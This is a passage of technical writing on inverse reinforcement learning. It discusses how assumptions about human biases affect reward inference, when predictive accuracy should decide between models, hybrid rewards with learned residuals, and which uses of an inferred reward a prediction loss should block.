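Hong and colleagues tested their result with simulated biases and with a policy cloned from ten people playing a moon-landing game. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play toward the cloned policy, the error in the inferred reward fell. This is encouraging evidence that better models of human error improve inverse reinforcement learning, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

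*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism and then inferred their rewards from their behavior. Making the standard assumption that these people were noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behavior and keeping the initial guess. For instance, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. If we assume this person is noisily rational, we would wrongly infer that the distant reward can't be much larger.

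Assuming the right kind of bias often improved inference a lot, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Chan and colleagues also found that sensible behavior can reveal very little about the reward. In a simulated merging task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four candidate rewards. Even with the correct planner, the inferred probabilities had a log loss of 1.383, against 1.386 for guessing. A reward model could therefore predict these drivers well without identifying their reward.

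### Whether prediction should decide

One could argue that the only public test of a reward is to check the forecasts made with it, since nobody can observe what a driver wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result strengthens this argument, because someone who blames the planner whenever the reward-based model predicts worse can defend any reward. Anyone who blames the planner should therefore propose a better one and show that it closes the gap with the direct model.

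But predicting ordinary held-out trips is only one test of a model's forecasts. The model without turns passes that test perfectly in the first city but fails in the second, where its errors are just as observable.

Others hold that rewards are for explaining behavior and forecasting the effects of changes, so researchers should judge them on those tasks. Tran and colleagues take a similar position. For explanation, they ask whether the weights have plausible signs and whether people switch between alternatives as the model predicts. For forecasting the effects of a policy change, they ask for a before-and-after test of a real change. If the only goal is to predict the next link in a stable environment, they think a cloned policy restricted to legal moves may be enough.

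This argument seems right about what to test, but people can use it to defend a weak model as long as nobody runs the tests. For many inferred rewards, the only supporting evidence is their fit to ordinary trips. If a direct model predicts those trips better, there is little reason to trust such a reward until someone finds the cause.

### Adding a learned residual to the reward

A hybrid model tries to combine good predictions with readable weights. Tran and colleagues describe one with the reward

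r(s, a) = β · x(s, a) + g(z(s, a))

The first term is a weighted sum of features x that matter for policy, such as time and cost, and the analyst can restrict the signs of its weights β. The second term, the residual, is a neural network g that uses inputs z to capture what the weighted sum misses. A planner then turns the total reward into predictions.

The residual can absorb part of the preference. If z includes travel time, a weight of −0.2 per minute in the first term and none in the residual gives the same predictions as −0.05 in the first term and −0.15 in the residual. Because the two versions have the same likelihood, fitting by likelihood could return the second, and an analyst who reads only β would then underestimate the value of time by a factor of four.

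Tran and colleagues list several safeguards, including penalties that keep the residual uncorrelated with the readable features and fitting the two parts in stages. These keep the residual from absorbing the effect of time, but they can bring back the problem with turns. Suppose minutes saved and turns avoided are correlated, though no longer perfectly, and the residual has the number of turns as an input. A residual that must be uncorrelated with time can capture only the variation in turns that time doesn't explain. The rest of the effect of turns is included in the weight on time, which stays near 0.4 instead of 0.2, even though the hybrid predicts perfectly.

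Moving turns into the readable part would be better, because the model can estimate their weight separately there. Tran and colleagues also recommend reporting whether adding the residual changes the readable weights. A large change is a reason to check for an omitted feature or absorption. Stable weights are reassuring only if the safeguards aren't causing the stability.

### Which uses a loss should stop

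How much a loss matters depends on its cause and on what the reward is for.

| Use of the reward | Loss that should stop it |
|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary trips | Any loss large enough to matter in practice |
| Estimating a trade-off, such as the value of time | A loss from something correlated with time or money |
| Forecasting a toll or closure | The same, or a loss from a wrong planner, or from habits or constraints that the change would affect |
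| Stating what people want, or optimizing it for them | Any substantial loss without a known cause |

For ordinary trips, the reward has no special claim, and an analyst should use whichever model predicts better at an acceptable cost.

When an inferred reward is used to estimate a trade-off, such as how many minutes a turn is worth, the reason it predicts worse than the direct model matters more than the size of the gap. Missing a habit unrelated to the trade-off would not rule out the estimate, but omitting a feature correlated with time would. If the reason is unknown, the analyst can add plausible features one at a time and check whether the estimate changes.

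More of the model has to be right to forecast the effect of a change. The driver's habit did not change the trade-off, but it distorted the forecast for a 20-minute saving. A closure might also break the habit, and drivers would then respond more strongly to time than before.

The riskiest use of an inferred reward is to optimize it on people's behalf. Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large error in behavior. A system that searches for the highest reward may also end up in situations that people rarely visit, where there was almost no data to fit the reward. The reward shouldn't be used this way if the reward-based model lost to a direct model and the loss is unexplained. Even if it didn't lose, as the omitted turns show, this use also needs evidence from outside the recorded trips, such as people's own judgments of the options the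 system picks.

If the reward-based model lost because of poor optimization, the analyst should refit it before using the inferred reward for any purpose, because the weights don't yet reflect even the model's own assumptions.
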